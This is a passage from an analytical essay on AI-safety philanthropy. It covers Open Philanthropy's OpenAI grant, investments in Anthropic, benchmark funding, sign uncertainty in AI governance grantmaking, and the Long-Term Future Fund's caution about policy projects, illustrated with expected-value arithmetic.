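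The benefits of the board seat are even harder to assess. Moskovitz says Karnofsky kept raising safety and governance with OpenAI's leaders and encouraged them to spend time on both. He also says that he isn't sure what he can legally share, and that it is hard to establish what any single director changed. Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by the partnership, but it has never published an example of a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was on the board.

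### Judging the grant from 2026

OpenAI has since become one of the most important companies in the world, as Open Philanthropy thought it might, but Open Philanthropy's influence over the company didn't last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and Toner lost her seat.

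OpenAI has since restructured. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Tyler Whitmer discusses how state attorneys general imposed conditions on the for-profit company and how its board came to be almost the same as the non-profit's. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

Critics argue that this was predictable, because people seldom turn down enormous profits to keep old promises. That is a fair objection to relying on a board seat, but Hoffman's objection in 2017 concerned the race with DeepMind, OpenAI's openness and the diversion of attention from safety groups. Defenders reply that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets showed a real chance that he would stay out, and that if he had, many of the same critics might now be praising the governance that Open Philanthropy helped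 to shape.

A single failure is weak evidence about whether the bet was sensible. Suppose two people in 2017 disagreed about the board seat, and one gave it a 30% chance of making OpenAI much safer while the other gave it 5%. The optimist then put the chance of failure at 70%, and the pessimist put it at 95%. Someone who was undecided between them and then saw the seat fail should raise the probability that the pessimist was right from 50% to only about 58%, which is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70).

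It is even harder to tell whether the grant made a catastrophe more or less likely. At $2,000 per death prevented, the figure in Coefficient Giving's illustration, $30 million would have prevented 15,000 deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a change of two in a million in the chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 16,000 deaths in expectation. If the grant lowered the chance by that much, it did slightly more good than preventing 15,000 deaths for certain, but if it raised the chance by that much, it did harm on the same scale. Nobody could detect such a small change by studying OpenAI's history, so the dispute over the grant will probably never be settled.

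The decision is easier to criticise than its results. Open Philanthropy could have seen that $10 million a year might help a laboratory build AI faster, even without predicting ChatGPT or the events of 2023. It could have published at least a rough estimate of that effect and explained why the board seat was worth it.

### Buying shares in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of its first money came from people who were worried about AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in its first major funding round, and about a year later Sam Bankman-Fried bought $500 million of non-voting shares through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wanted to study safety and build powerful models.

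In a public exchange with a critic, Tallinn described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gives three reasons. Well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest wouldn't stop them. The more his investments earn, the more he can give away. And he thinks his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

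His last reason can make a volatile investment better than a safe one with the same average return. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if AI advances quickly. A safe investment will be worth $10 million either way. An AI investment will be worth $20 million if AI advances quickly and nothing if it advances slowly. The safe investment then does 0.5 × 10 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 20 units of good, and the AI investment does 0.5 × 20 × 3 = 30.

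This calculation assumes that buying the shares does not itself make fast, dangerous AI more likely. Tallinn argues that venture capitalists would have supplied the money anyway, perhaps at a higher valuation. As he understands it, Anthropic's founders turned to investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

If that is right, the founders may have accepted a lower price for their shares so they could choose the buyers. Hoffman's argument about the OpenAI board seat applies here too, since people who give up money usually get something else for it. Among other things, the founders got freedom from impatient shareholders, which may well have been good for safety. They may also have gained a reputation that helped them hire. Tallinn thinks it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors helped with early recruiting, though he isn't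 sure.

Tallinn's critic objected that the investment looked like an endorsement and could make it harder for him to speak against the company later. It might also have strengthened competition between AI companies, and the critic would have preferred safety funders to agree not to help start another one. Tallinn concedes that the signal of approval made him hesitate. He discussed it at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and he knows of someone else who declined to invest largely for that reason. But he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined too.

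The proposal for a joint refusal is the strongest part of the criticism. Tallinn says his policy tends to match those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Venture capital could have replaced any one of these funders, but it would have been harder to replace the goodwill of the whole AI safety community, including the researchers Anthropic wanted to hire. The critic admits, however, that a joint refusal would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost the community both influence and profits.

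The objection about silence has less support. Tallinn's published giving priorities have included speed limits on AI and a global off-switch, which would restrict the companies he invests in. Still, he and the safety groups that depend on him gain financially when those companies grow. Coefficient Giving has decided to pass any shares it obtains to a bed-net charity, which avoids that conflict but gives up the extra safety money that Tallinn's policy is meant to produce.

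The critic also suggested that investors publish their concerns about a company before buying shares, so that engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for. This would take very little effort and would partly address the worry about endorsement.

### Paying to measure AI

Funders can also speed up AI by funding research into what it can do. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* that Open Philanthropy would fund studies of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Some experts expected AI to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought its abilities were overstated and would soon reach their limits. Better measurements might help settle the dispute so that governments could prepare.

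One call was for benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Open Philanthropy complained that almost no existing benchmarks tested the difficult, open-ended work that most human professions involve. It wanted benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A companion call invited other research on what language models could do and how they would affect the world.

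Four days later, in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), Cotra wrote that such work has large benefits but "can also accelerate AI capabilities", for instance by revealing commercial uses. The calls had already gone out, but she raised the danger early enough to affect which proposals Open Philanthropy funded. The main text of the OpenAI announcement had no comparable warning.

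A benchmark can also speed up AI more directly. Suppose researchers collect a thousand real software bugs and write automatic tests to check whether each one has been fixed. Policymakers can use the results to judge how close AI is to doing a programmer's job. But a developer can also train an agent on similar bugs, using similar tests to reward the fixes that work. Even a developer that never trains on such tasks can use a low score to see where its product is weak.

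Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark of this type, to test agents on software engineering. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the project, says his research goal is to build intelligent agents. People who build agents tend to know how to test them well, so choosing him made a good benchmark more likely. But some of the money went to a laboratory that was advancing the same ability it was measuring.

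According to Coefficient Giving, the companion call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, including one for an expert panel to forecast AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* describes a later call, which offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant until April 2025. The call was for harder benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, better testing methods, and better access to models for outside testers. This narrower focus probably reduces the risk of speeding up AI, because companies can make much more money from an agent that repairs software than from one that scores well on a test of knowledge about pathogens. However, someone could steal the answers to such a test.

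Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has supported, has built benchmarks and measures trends in AI, such as the computing power that goes into new models. In 2025 some of its staff left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work and makes simulated workplaces in which AI developers can train agents. Making these workplaces requires much the same skill as making a good benchmark, because both need realistic tasks and reliable scoring.

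The founders of Mechanize might have started a similar company without ever working at Epoch, so it would be wrong to hold Epoch's funders responsible for the whole company. But a reviewer who asked only whether Epoch's reports and benchmarks could speed up AI would have missed the possibility that its staff would use what they had learned to speed it up themselves. Funders can't prevent people from changing jobs, and it would be foolish to refuse every grant that trains someone. They can ask what an applicant's staff think about speeding up AI, and give the answer more weight when the staff's skills would be valuable to an AI developer.

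### Speculative or risky

The OpenAI grant was risky, and Karnofsky's own warning about racing was enough to show that in 2017. Open Philanthropy instead presented it as speculative, with a small chance of a very large success and money that would probably do some good in any case. Open Philanthropy may still have been right to make the grant. A seat on the board of a company that might build transformative AI was a rare opportunity, and the expected benefits may have been larger than the expected harm. But in its public case for the grant, Open Philanthropy weighed the benefits against only one doubt, about openness, and said that this doubt had largely gone away.

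Tallinn and Cotra both recognised that their projects might do harm, and went ahead. Cotra judged that shared knowledge of AI's abilities was worth having. Tallinn argued mainly that other investors would have supplied the money anyway. Moskovitz makes much the same argument about OpenAI.

That argument can excuse a funder from blame for a harm, but it also limits the credit the funder can claim. If venture capitalists would have paid for Anthropic's early research, Tallinn can't take credit for the safety work in it. He can still take credit for the profits he gives away and whatever good came from keeping more impatient investors out. The case for crediting the OpenAI grant is stronger, because another donor could have replaced the money but would probably not have sent Karnofsky to the board. If someone else would have published a benchmark anyway, its funder deserves neither blame for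 helping developers nor credit for informing governments.

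## AI governance grants when the sign of a goal is unknown

The OpenAI grant could have done harm as a side effect, by helping to bring powerful AI sooner. Grants to influence AI policy raise a more basic doubt about whether the goal itself is good, because a campaign can win the law it wanted and still leave the world worse off. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's giving in this area, explained how he handled that doubt. By "AI governance" he meant the norms, laws, politics and institutions that shape AI's effects on society, including those inside companies.

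Muehlhauser took his model of a hit from the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it began to break up in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on how to keep control of the arsenal. Carter and his colleagues presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help the former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

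Nearly everyone agreed that Soviet warheads should not reach terrorists, so the foundations mainly had to ask whether the work would succeed. Muehlhauser could not assume similar agreement about goals in AI policy.

### Goals that might backfire

Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether the overall value of achieving a goal would be positive or negative. He applied it to intermediate goals, which are steps, such as passing a law, that a funder hopes will make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely.

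One of his examples is tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. Regulation might make companies there test their systems more carefully and so reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But it might also give an advantage to developers in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. If those developers took the lead, the most powerful systems would be built in the countries least likely to handle them well.

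His other example is speeding up AI in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, which could help countries cooperate. But faster AI development would also leave less time to develop and test safeguards. Karnofsky's view of faster progress changed from favourable to unfavourable between 2016 and 2023.

A funder can often learn about a campaign's chances of passing a law by talking to legislators and counting votes. To judge whether the law would help, the funder has to predict how companies and rival governments would respond over many years, and how those responses would affect a technology that doesn't exist yet. Muehlhauser wrote that he met this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment work, though he thought technical grants had some of it too.

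### What a possible harm costs

In a footnote, Muehlhauser worked out the effect on a $1 million grant. In the speculative version, the grant has a 60% chance of having roughly no impact and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000.

In the risky version, the grant has a 40% chance of no impact, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and still a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good. The expected value is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000. The grant is half as cost-effective as the version without the risk of harm, even though it is twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

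The table holds the chance of success at 40% and varies the chance of harm. As the chance of harm increases, the cost per unit rises slowly at first and then very fast. The rows for 0% and 20% are Muehlhauser's, and the others extend his example.

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Chance of no impact | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 30 units | about $33,000 |
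| 20% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 0 units | no net benefit at any price |

If the grant could do no harm but had only a 20% chance of success, its expected value would again be 20 units, even though it would fail 80% of the time. A funder can tolerate many failures that have no impact, but each harmful failure of this size cancels a hit. This is why Muehlhauser concluded that hits-based giving "can accommodate more failure of the 'no impact' variety" than of the "negative impact" variety.

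He added that he was not "suggesting anything different from normal cost-benefit analysis". Sign uncertainty therefore did not rule out a grant by itself, but it lowered the grant's expected value, often far enough to put the goal below Open Philanthropy's threshold for benefit per dollar. A funder willing to pay up to $40,000 per unit would make the speculative grant and refuse the risky one. The risky grant does good on average, but the funder could do more good with the money elsewhere. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had not yet settled on a threshold for longtermist grants.

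The example is simpler than a real decision in two ways. It makes the harm as large as the benefit, whereas a 4% chance of 1,000 units of harm would cancel the speculative grant's expected benefit of 40 units. It also treats the probabilities as known. If a funder can only narrow the chance of harm to between 10% and 50%, the expected value could be anything from plus 30 units to minus 10. Muehlhauser referred readers to a 2020 article by Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea for more on the problem.

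The same arithmetic shows why a funder might pay for research before advocacy. Suppose Open Philanthropy will pay up to $40,000 per unit, and a study could reveal in advance whether the risky grant would do harm. Open Philanthropy would cancel the grant in the 20% of cases where the study found it would do harm, and make it in the other 80%. On average it would spend $800,000 and get 40 units, which it values at $1.6 million, so the study would be worth up to $800,000, nearly as much as the grant itself. Studies seldom give such clear answers, but even a partial answer can help with every later grant towards the same goal.

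### Where the money went

Muehlhauser wrote that he had directed his grants towards four kinds of work because of sign uncertainty. He funded research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, and field-building, which means recruiting and training people and setting up institutions where they can work. He also funded training and advice for governments and companies, and research and advocacy on the few goals he had come to think were good. He had no fixed list of those goals because his expectations kept changing as he learned more.

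The 37 grants he listed, made between 2015 and 2020, mostly fit this description. By his own rough guesses, governance received more than 90% of the money in 22 of them, between 35% and 90% in four (including the OpenAI grant), and less than 35% in eleven. Seventeen of the grants were made in 2020. His list gave no dollar amounts, so these counts show what kinds of project he chose but not where most of the money went.

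The listed research grants included several for Allan Dafoe and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The field-building grants included a set of scholarships and three grants to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The policy advice was mainly for policymakers in Washington. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received a grant in 2019, and the Wilson Center, a research institute, received three for work that included AI seminars for congressional staff. No grant on the list is named after a campaign for a particular law, although some recipients, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, do campaign for laws.

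He was readiest to promote assurance, meaning methods for becoming highly confident that an AI system will work as intended. Better assurance is probably good overall, and it looks like one of the safest goals in the field because it is hard to see why anyone would want less reliable systems. But its effect depends on what people do with the confidence it gives them. For example, a general who trusts the test results may put AI into weapons that he would otherwise have kept under human control.

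Research could backfire in a similar way. Muehlhauser praised CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain, which identified the countries and companies that make the most advanced chips and described what governments could do about it. A government can use that knowledge to require safety features in chips, but also to hold back a rival, which may make the two less willing to cooperate. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of high-end chips and the equipment for making them. It might well have done this without CSET. Even after the controls took effect, Muehlhauser saw both pros and cons in them.

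Field-building postpones the problem. Someone who takes a scholarship in 2020 may be advising a senator by 2026, when it may be clearer which laws would help. If it isn't, the adviser will still have to recommend something, and the scholarship's value will depend on whether that advice is good. A funder can reduce this risk by choosing people who change their minds when the evidence changes, but it can't control what they later do.

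Muehlhauser suspected that some governance work had helped, including some paid for by other funders. He wrote that each piece had presumably helped by only a very small amount, and typically with "some remaining sign uncertainty". The list is therefore best read as a set of bets on which he thought the chance of harm was low enough.

### Little agreement among the experts

The plan depended on research eventually showing which goals were good, but by 2021 it had not. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) reported "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals were net-positive, after hundreds of hours of discussion between Muehlhauser and other experienced people in the field. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Muehlhauser thought there might be less agreement than a few years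 earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

This limited whom he could fund. If he had known that a goal was good, he could have funded anyone who pursued it effectively, whatever their reasons. Because he didn't know, he wanted people who shared his concern for the long-run future and could work out the goals themselves. He estimated that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist, and most of his governance money had gone to people outside that group. It was also hard to design a research project that people outside the group could carry out and that would still answer his question. As a result, he had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as Open Philanthropy wanted.

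Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank, which reported the results in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, researchers wrote to 229 people they believed knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. The survey listed 53 possible goals and asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each. Respondents could also propose other goals and describe their "theory of victory", a broad plan for how humanity could safely get through the arrival of transformative AI. They also estimated when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe.

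MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced the survey on a forum in March 2023. Their post did not include how much the respondents disagreed or which goals they thought harmful. They put a summary of the results in an online folder and asked readers to request access and follow a policy on sharing its contents. One reader asked why the findings were not in the post. In July, MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed, but kept the sharing policy.

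Some caution about publishing such results is reasonable, because a respondent's opinion that a popular bill would make a catastrophe more likely could start a political fight without improving the bill. But a donor considering whether to fund a campaign for the bill needs that warning, and many small donors will never open the folder. In this case, it was easier to learn that somebody had collected information about which goals might be harmful than to find the information itself.

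Even the full answers could not settle the sign of a goal. Fewer than half of the people the researchers contacted gave their opinions, and people who have read the same essays may share the same mistakes. Respondents may also object to funding a goal because it is hopeless or because it is dangerous, and asking how they feel about funding it may not separate the two reasons. The answers also dated quickly. One of the people behind the survey later wrote on LessWrong that they had carried it out before ChatGPT and the events that followed opened new policy opportunities, so readers might notice odd omissions.

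Experts agreed much more about what AI companies should do. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found overwhelming support among 51 experts for practices such as assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders audit it. Most of these practices require a company to find out more about a system before many people use it, which is easier to agree on than whether a government should speed up AI or slow it down. However, some of the experts worked at AI companies and may have found it easy to endorse precautions their employers were already taking.

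### Twelve policies

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published in April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) quoted his earlier remark about the difficulty of choosing goals and wrote that "much has changed since then". Recent advances in AI had led many people to ask him for ideas, and he now had twelve that he thought would reduce existential risk in expectation. He presented them as his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's, and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares.

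Several of his twelve proposals would help a government see what AI developers were doing. It would track advanced chips, license large clusters of them, and require developers to report certain accidents. Other proposals would let it act on what it learned, for example through licences to develop the most capable models and switches that could quickly shut down a large data centre. He also proposed security requirements to stop thieves from copying dangerous models, and safety tests, some of them run by an independent auditor.

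Policies like these are less exposed to sign uncertainty than a law that simply speeds AI up or slows it down. A government that can shut down a data centre doesn't have to do so, and can wait until it knows more. Muehlhauser similarly thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI during a future period of greatest danger than to slow it immediately.

These policies could still do harm. A licensing system might protect companies that already have licences from new competitors, some of which might have been more careful. Muehlhauser warned that government money for alignment research could also backfire if officials defined the research too loosely, because it might advance AI's abilities faster than the methods for controlling them. He said that any of the policies might turn out to do more harm than good, either on further analysis or once a government tried it.

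In 2022 he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year later he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though he said that more analysis could "flip me back". If he had made a grant in 2022 to campaign for those subsidies, he would have thought it slightly bad by 2023.

The caution also had a drawback. Open Philanthropy had been making grants in this area since about 2015, but Muehlhauser knew of no policy on his list that anyone had worked out in enough detail for a government to adopt immediately, though experts had begun to draft most of them. A funder that had backed more detailed policy work earlier would have paid for some bad proposals, but it might also have had good ones ready when politicians became interested. Open Philanthropy could have paid for drafting without deciding whether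 to campaign for the policies, because a finished draft does no harm while it is unused.

### Choosing goals in 2026

Open Philanthropy later invited anyone to apply for governance funding in six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international cooperation, law, and analysis of possible threats. New projects could typically expect $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. By October 2024, staff had received so many strong applications that they raised the bar for taking one further, according to its *Request for proposals*. Open Philanthropy was also willing to give general support to 501(c)(4) organisations, American non-profits that can lobby much more freely than charities.

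More than twenty other philanthropists had asked Open Philanthropy to tell them about promising grants. It estimated that their giving in this area would probably exceed $50 million in 2024. If Open Philanthropy misjudged whether a goal was beneficial or harmful, some of these donors could repeat the mistake, although together they turned down most of its recommendations.

Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving by the time the call closed on 25 January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that staff examined whether applicants had identified the main ways their project might do harm, but did not require projects to be free of risk. At the first stage, staff looked mainly at the applicant's plan, record and judgement, and left a thorough review of the project's risks until the full application. This order saves time and, if the later review is serious, still lets staff assess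 the risks before any money is paid.

Coefficient Giving's call for proposals endorsed no particular bill. It said that certain policies "might be valuable" but typically needed more development and debate, and it offered to pay for research arguing that a proposal would be unwise. This directly addresses uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm, because groups that promote a policy have little reason to look for evidence against it. Coefficient Giving also described itself as nonpartisan and invited proposals from across the political spectrum.

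Coefficient Giving has since become more willing to choose goals itself. It expected its governance giving to grow in 2026, but moved staff away from the open call and towards finding gaps that nobody was filling. According to its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, staff outline a project, look for someone to lead it, and persuade that person to take the money. The gaps they had in mind included better reporting of AI accidents, technology for checking whether countries obey an AI treaty, and policy advice and advocacy in countries that other funders had neglected. *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, compares the institutions they would build to aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors.

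Coefficient Giving therefore now backs specific goals and pays people to develop and advocate policies. It says it made this change because neither it nor other funders receive promising proposals for most of the work they want done. It doesn't claim that anyone has resolved the disagreements Muehlhauser described in 2021, and other people still find them hard. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive, reports in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals "look great at first glance" but become messy when its staff trace their effects through a scenario.

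Some of the new goals are easier to defend than others. Accident reports would be useful to people whether they want AI development to speed up or stop. Tools for checking compliance would let countries make agreements they could not otherwise trust, without committing them to any. The value of advocacy in a neglected country depends much more on what the advocates ask for, so grants for it need the closest check for harm.

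Recruiting founders also makes Coefficient Giving more responsible for the results. Tallinn can argue that someone else would have funded Anthropic, but Coefficient Giving can't easily say the same about a project it designed because nobody else had proposed one.

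## The Long-Term Future Fund's higher bar for policy projects

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had much less time than Muehlhauser, who could spend hundreds of hours discussing which policy goals were good. In 2020 five volunteers ran the fund, and even after it grew, its managers typically gave it three to ten hours a week. They funded plenty of long shots but were much warier of projects that dealt with policymakers. Their reasons came out in August 2022, when a former grantee complained in public.

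### Betting on unknown people

In a public Q&A in December 2020, Adam Gleave, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, described its approach as hits-based. He argued that employers are rightly wary of people who might prove either excellent or useless, because firing someone hurts morale. The fund could pay such a person to work independently for a while, and employers could then judge the results. If the work went badly, the fund would not renew the grant.

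The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants worth about $1.65 million, has several examples. The fund gave Marc-Everin Carauleanu $2,491 to write about what the evolution of altruism might teach alignment researchers. He had little record in AI safety, and none of the managers knew much about him. Logan Strohl got $80,000 to develop a method for thinking about confusing research questions, though Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought it quite likely to produce little of value.

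The managers also took chances on policy research. They gave $135,000 to the Legal Priorities Project, a new organisation whose academic legal research might one day influence policymakers. Daniel Eth, who evaluated it, doubted that academic arguments often change laws. He still thought a new organisation without a long record was worth funding if it had a plausible plan and "no apparent large downside risk". One of its researchers would study dual-use research, which can be used both to prevent harm and to cause it. Eth was reassured because she had already written about the danger of spreading dual-use information.

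### The complaint of August 2022

In 2019 Sam Hilton received one of the fund's few policy grants, for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in the British Parliament. In 2022 he argued on a forum that the fund almost never paid for new projects to influence policy, even though it encouraged policy people to apply.

The fund's payout reports listed only one grant for influencing policy, which was Hilton's own, and the managers told him of at least one more. Without looking for them, he knew of five applicants the fund had rejected: someone at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and a group planning a mass campaign. He thought all of them looked competent, and one later got money from FTX. Several applicants had also received puzzling feedback: the fund told some that it saw "high downside risks" but couldn't say what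 they were, and others that their project might succeed and then be hard to shut down. Staff had also told Hilton directly that they applied a higher bar to policy work.

Hilton called his evidence circumstantial. He accepted that the rejected projects might have been harmful, that the fund might have received few good ones, and that things might have improved since he wrote his notes about a year earlier. The five rejections are very weak evidence. In 2020 the fund made 34 grants from 211 applications, an acceptance rate of about 16%. If policy applicants had the same chance as everyone else, five independent applications would all fail about 42% of the time (0.84⁵). The payout reports were also incomplete. Habryka said nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about them, so the managers often referred the good ones to private donors. Both counts are therefore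 much weaker evidence than the staff's admission.

Asya Bergal, who had chaired the fund since February 2021, confirmed what the staff had said. The fund regularly paid for policy research, including work at GovAI and by doctoral students. But it had made only three grants in the past year for work with policymakers, two of them for new projects. Bergal said her bar for such work was much higher, and she thought it should be. She preferred applicants with policy experience, and in close cases she relied heavily on people who already worked in policy. A badly run project could make their own work harder, so she thought they had a stake in the decision.

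### Four ways for a policy project to do harm

Bergal worried that a project might push for a bad policy, or turn an important issue into a partisan one. It might also leave officials thinking that people who care about the long-term future are unpleasant, unrealistic or incompetent, or take up the space a better project would need. Another commenter, who knew how several effective altruist funders worked, thought those funders exaggerated all four dangers.

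The commenter pointed out that lobbyists, think tanks, journalists and officials already fight over every important decision, so a newcomer can hardly change a law without persuading many of them, and they will usually stop a bad policy or water it down. Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to produce a harmful law, but said the danger was greater for projects that were unusually good at getting policies adopted. If the opposition stops nearly everything, though, it stops good proposals too, and the project has little chance of a hit. The commenter's argument favours policy grants only if opponents block bad ideas more reliably than good ones. They may, but a company facing an expensive safety rule will probably lobby against it whether or not the rule is good.

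The commenter thought that election campaigns were much more likely than ordinary policy work to make an issue partisan, and that even campaigns might not. Carrick Flynn had just run for Congress on effective altruist themes, with the support of two of the largest Democratic donors. He lost the Democratic primary, and longtermism did not become a partisan issue. Bergal accepted that this harm, too, was very unlikely for most grants. One lost primary is weak evidence, as the commenter partly acknowledged, but a small grant to brief officials is much less partisan than a run for Congress.

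Bergal conceded less about bad impressions. The commenter argued that an off-putting or incompetent person would get nowhere, wasting the money but doing little damage, and that policymakers' opinions would depend more on press coverage and on longtermism's prominent allies, who included several billionaires. Bergal replied that people who want an official's attention often get it, and that the official forms an opinion of them whether or not any policy follows. She was right that incompetence doesn't prevent a first meeting. But FTX, whose founder had been one of the best-known donors to longtermist causes, collapsed three months later. The scandal probably hurt the movement's reputation more than many awkward meetings could have, so the commenter was probably right that famous allies matter more than meetings, but wrong to assume that they would help.

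The commenter said that any new organisation might crowd out others, and that a government has too many points of access for one group to occupy them all. Bergal agreed that the problem was not unique to policy, but she had seen it happen to other projects. She worried less that officials would run out of time than that other longtermists might assume somebody was already doing the work or feel awkward about competing.

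This harm depends on whether a better project would otherwise appear, and a funder can sometimes check that. In 2019 Habryka similarly worried that AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers try out research, might cause lasting problems in Europe if it became the main meeting place for alignment researchers there and wasn't good enough. Before the fund gave it another $85,000 in 2021, he surveyed some past participants. None reported substantial harm, and he concluded there was enough demand for several such programmes. It would be harder to find out whether a better lobbyist had stayed away.

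Habryka considered himself the fund's strongest sceptic about policy work. Many people in government had told him that thinking clearly there was very hard, and he thought that trying to place allies in government was somewhat uncooperative. He put similarly hard questions to alignment researchers, asking why they expected to make progress when so few others had. But he believed that additional bad alignment research would do less harm than additional bad advocacy.

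That seems right for weak research, which other researchers can ignore. A weak advocate can do harm if officials remember a bad meeting and refuse the next one. The comparison is less clear when both projects succeed. Good alignment research may also make AI more capable, and a well-made benchmark can help a developer train better agents.

### What a refusal costs

The commenter's broader charge was that funders judged these harms by impression. According to the commenter, they rarely described a specific danger, estimated its probability and compared it with the possible benefits. They also almost never asked what would happen if they refused funding, even though a policymaker who doesn't hear from a cautious longtermist may hear from someone with worse advice.

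Hilton had similarly argued that a grant can make a project safer, for example by paying for a good communications person. Some projects exist to reduce the risks of policy work, such as one that helped longtermist academics deal with policymakers. He also argued that delay can waste a rare opportunity, as he thought had happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. And if funders keep paying for research but not for action, people who want to act may conclude that the movement has no place for them.

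Suppose a policy project has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 20 units, so refusing it forgoes 20 units on average, minus whatever good the money does elsewhere. If a communications adviser would halve the chance of harm, the expected value rises to 25. A funder who looks only at the 10% chance of harm will miss both the 20 units and the cheap way to gain five more. If another donor pays for the project anyway, as FTX did for one of Hilton's five, the refusal prevents no harm.

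Bergal replied that a numerical risk analysis for every application would be nice, but the managers didn't have time. More importantly, none of the rejected projects she could remember had seemed to have a huge upside. Typically, the proposed policies did not seem very good, and something about the people or the plan also made the project risky. The commenter accepted this as fair, having had less contact with this fund than with some others.

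If Bergal was right, the concern about harm may have decided few cases by itself. Three invented projects illustrate why, assuming a fund requires at least 40 units of expected net benefit from a grant of a given size.

| Project | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net | Decision if the fund ignores harm | Decision if the fund counts harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak proposal, small danger | 30 | 10 | 20 | Refuse | Refuse |
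| Good proposal, larger danger | 50 | 20 | 30 | Fund | Refuse |
| Excellent proposal, larger danger | 70 | 20 | 50 | Fund | Fund |

Possible harm changes the decision only for the good proposal. Bergal said most of the rejections she remembered were like the weak one, which the fund would have refused anyway. If so, a lower bar for policy projects would have helped few of Hilton's applicants, and the managers should have told them that their proposals were not strong enough, because applicants can improve a weak proposal but can't address a danger that nobody has specified to them.

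However, Bergal was relying on memory, and her views of particular grants drew heavily on other people's advice. Managers who already think a project is dangerous may also underrate its benefits. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because the fund never published separate estimates of benefit and harm for the projects it rejected.

As with Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty, a higher bar for policy work can follow from ordinary expected-value reasoning. In the example, a project with 20 units of expected harm needs 60 units of expected benefit to pass. Bergal's higher bar may have been a rough way to make that adjustment without the calculation.

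Hilton later wrote that he and Bergal had talked past each other, since he had been discussing how to manage risks and she the size of the benefits. He disagreed that good proposals were scarce, citing a database of more than 250 of them. He also said that in two years of policy work he had never run out of low-risk things to ask for on AI, such as caution in its military use. But he agreed that British AI policy was very unlikely to prevent an AI catastrophe.

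He was more hopeful about policy work on other dangers. He thought AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, but that British policy work could address those risks about six times as easily. On those numbers, work on the other risks would do about twice as much good as work on AI. None of the applications he knew of focused on AI, but Bergal said many of the projects the fund had rejected did, so they may have disagreed partly because they had different projects in mind.

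### Looking for a grant refused as harmful

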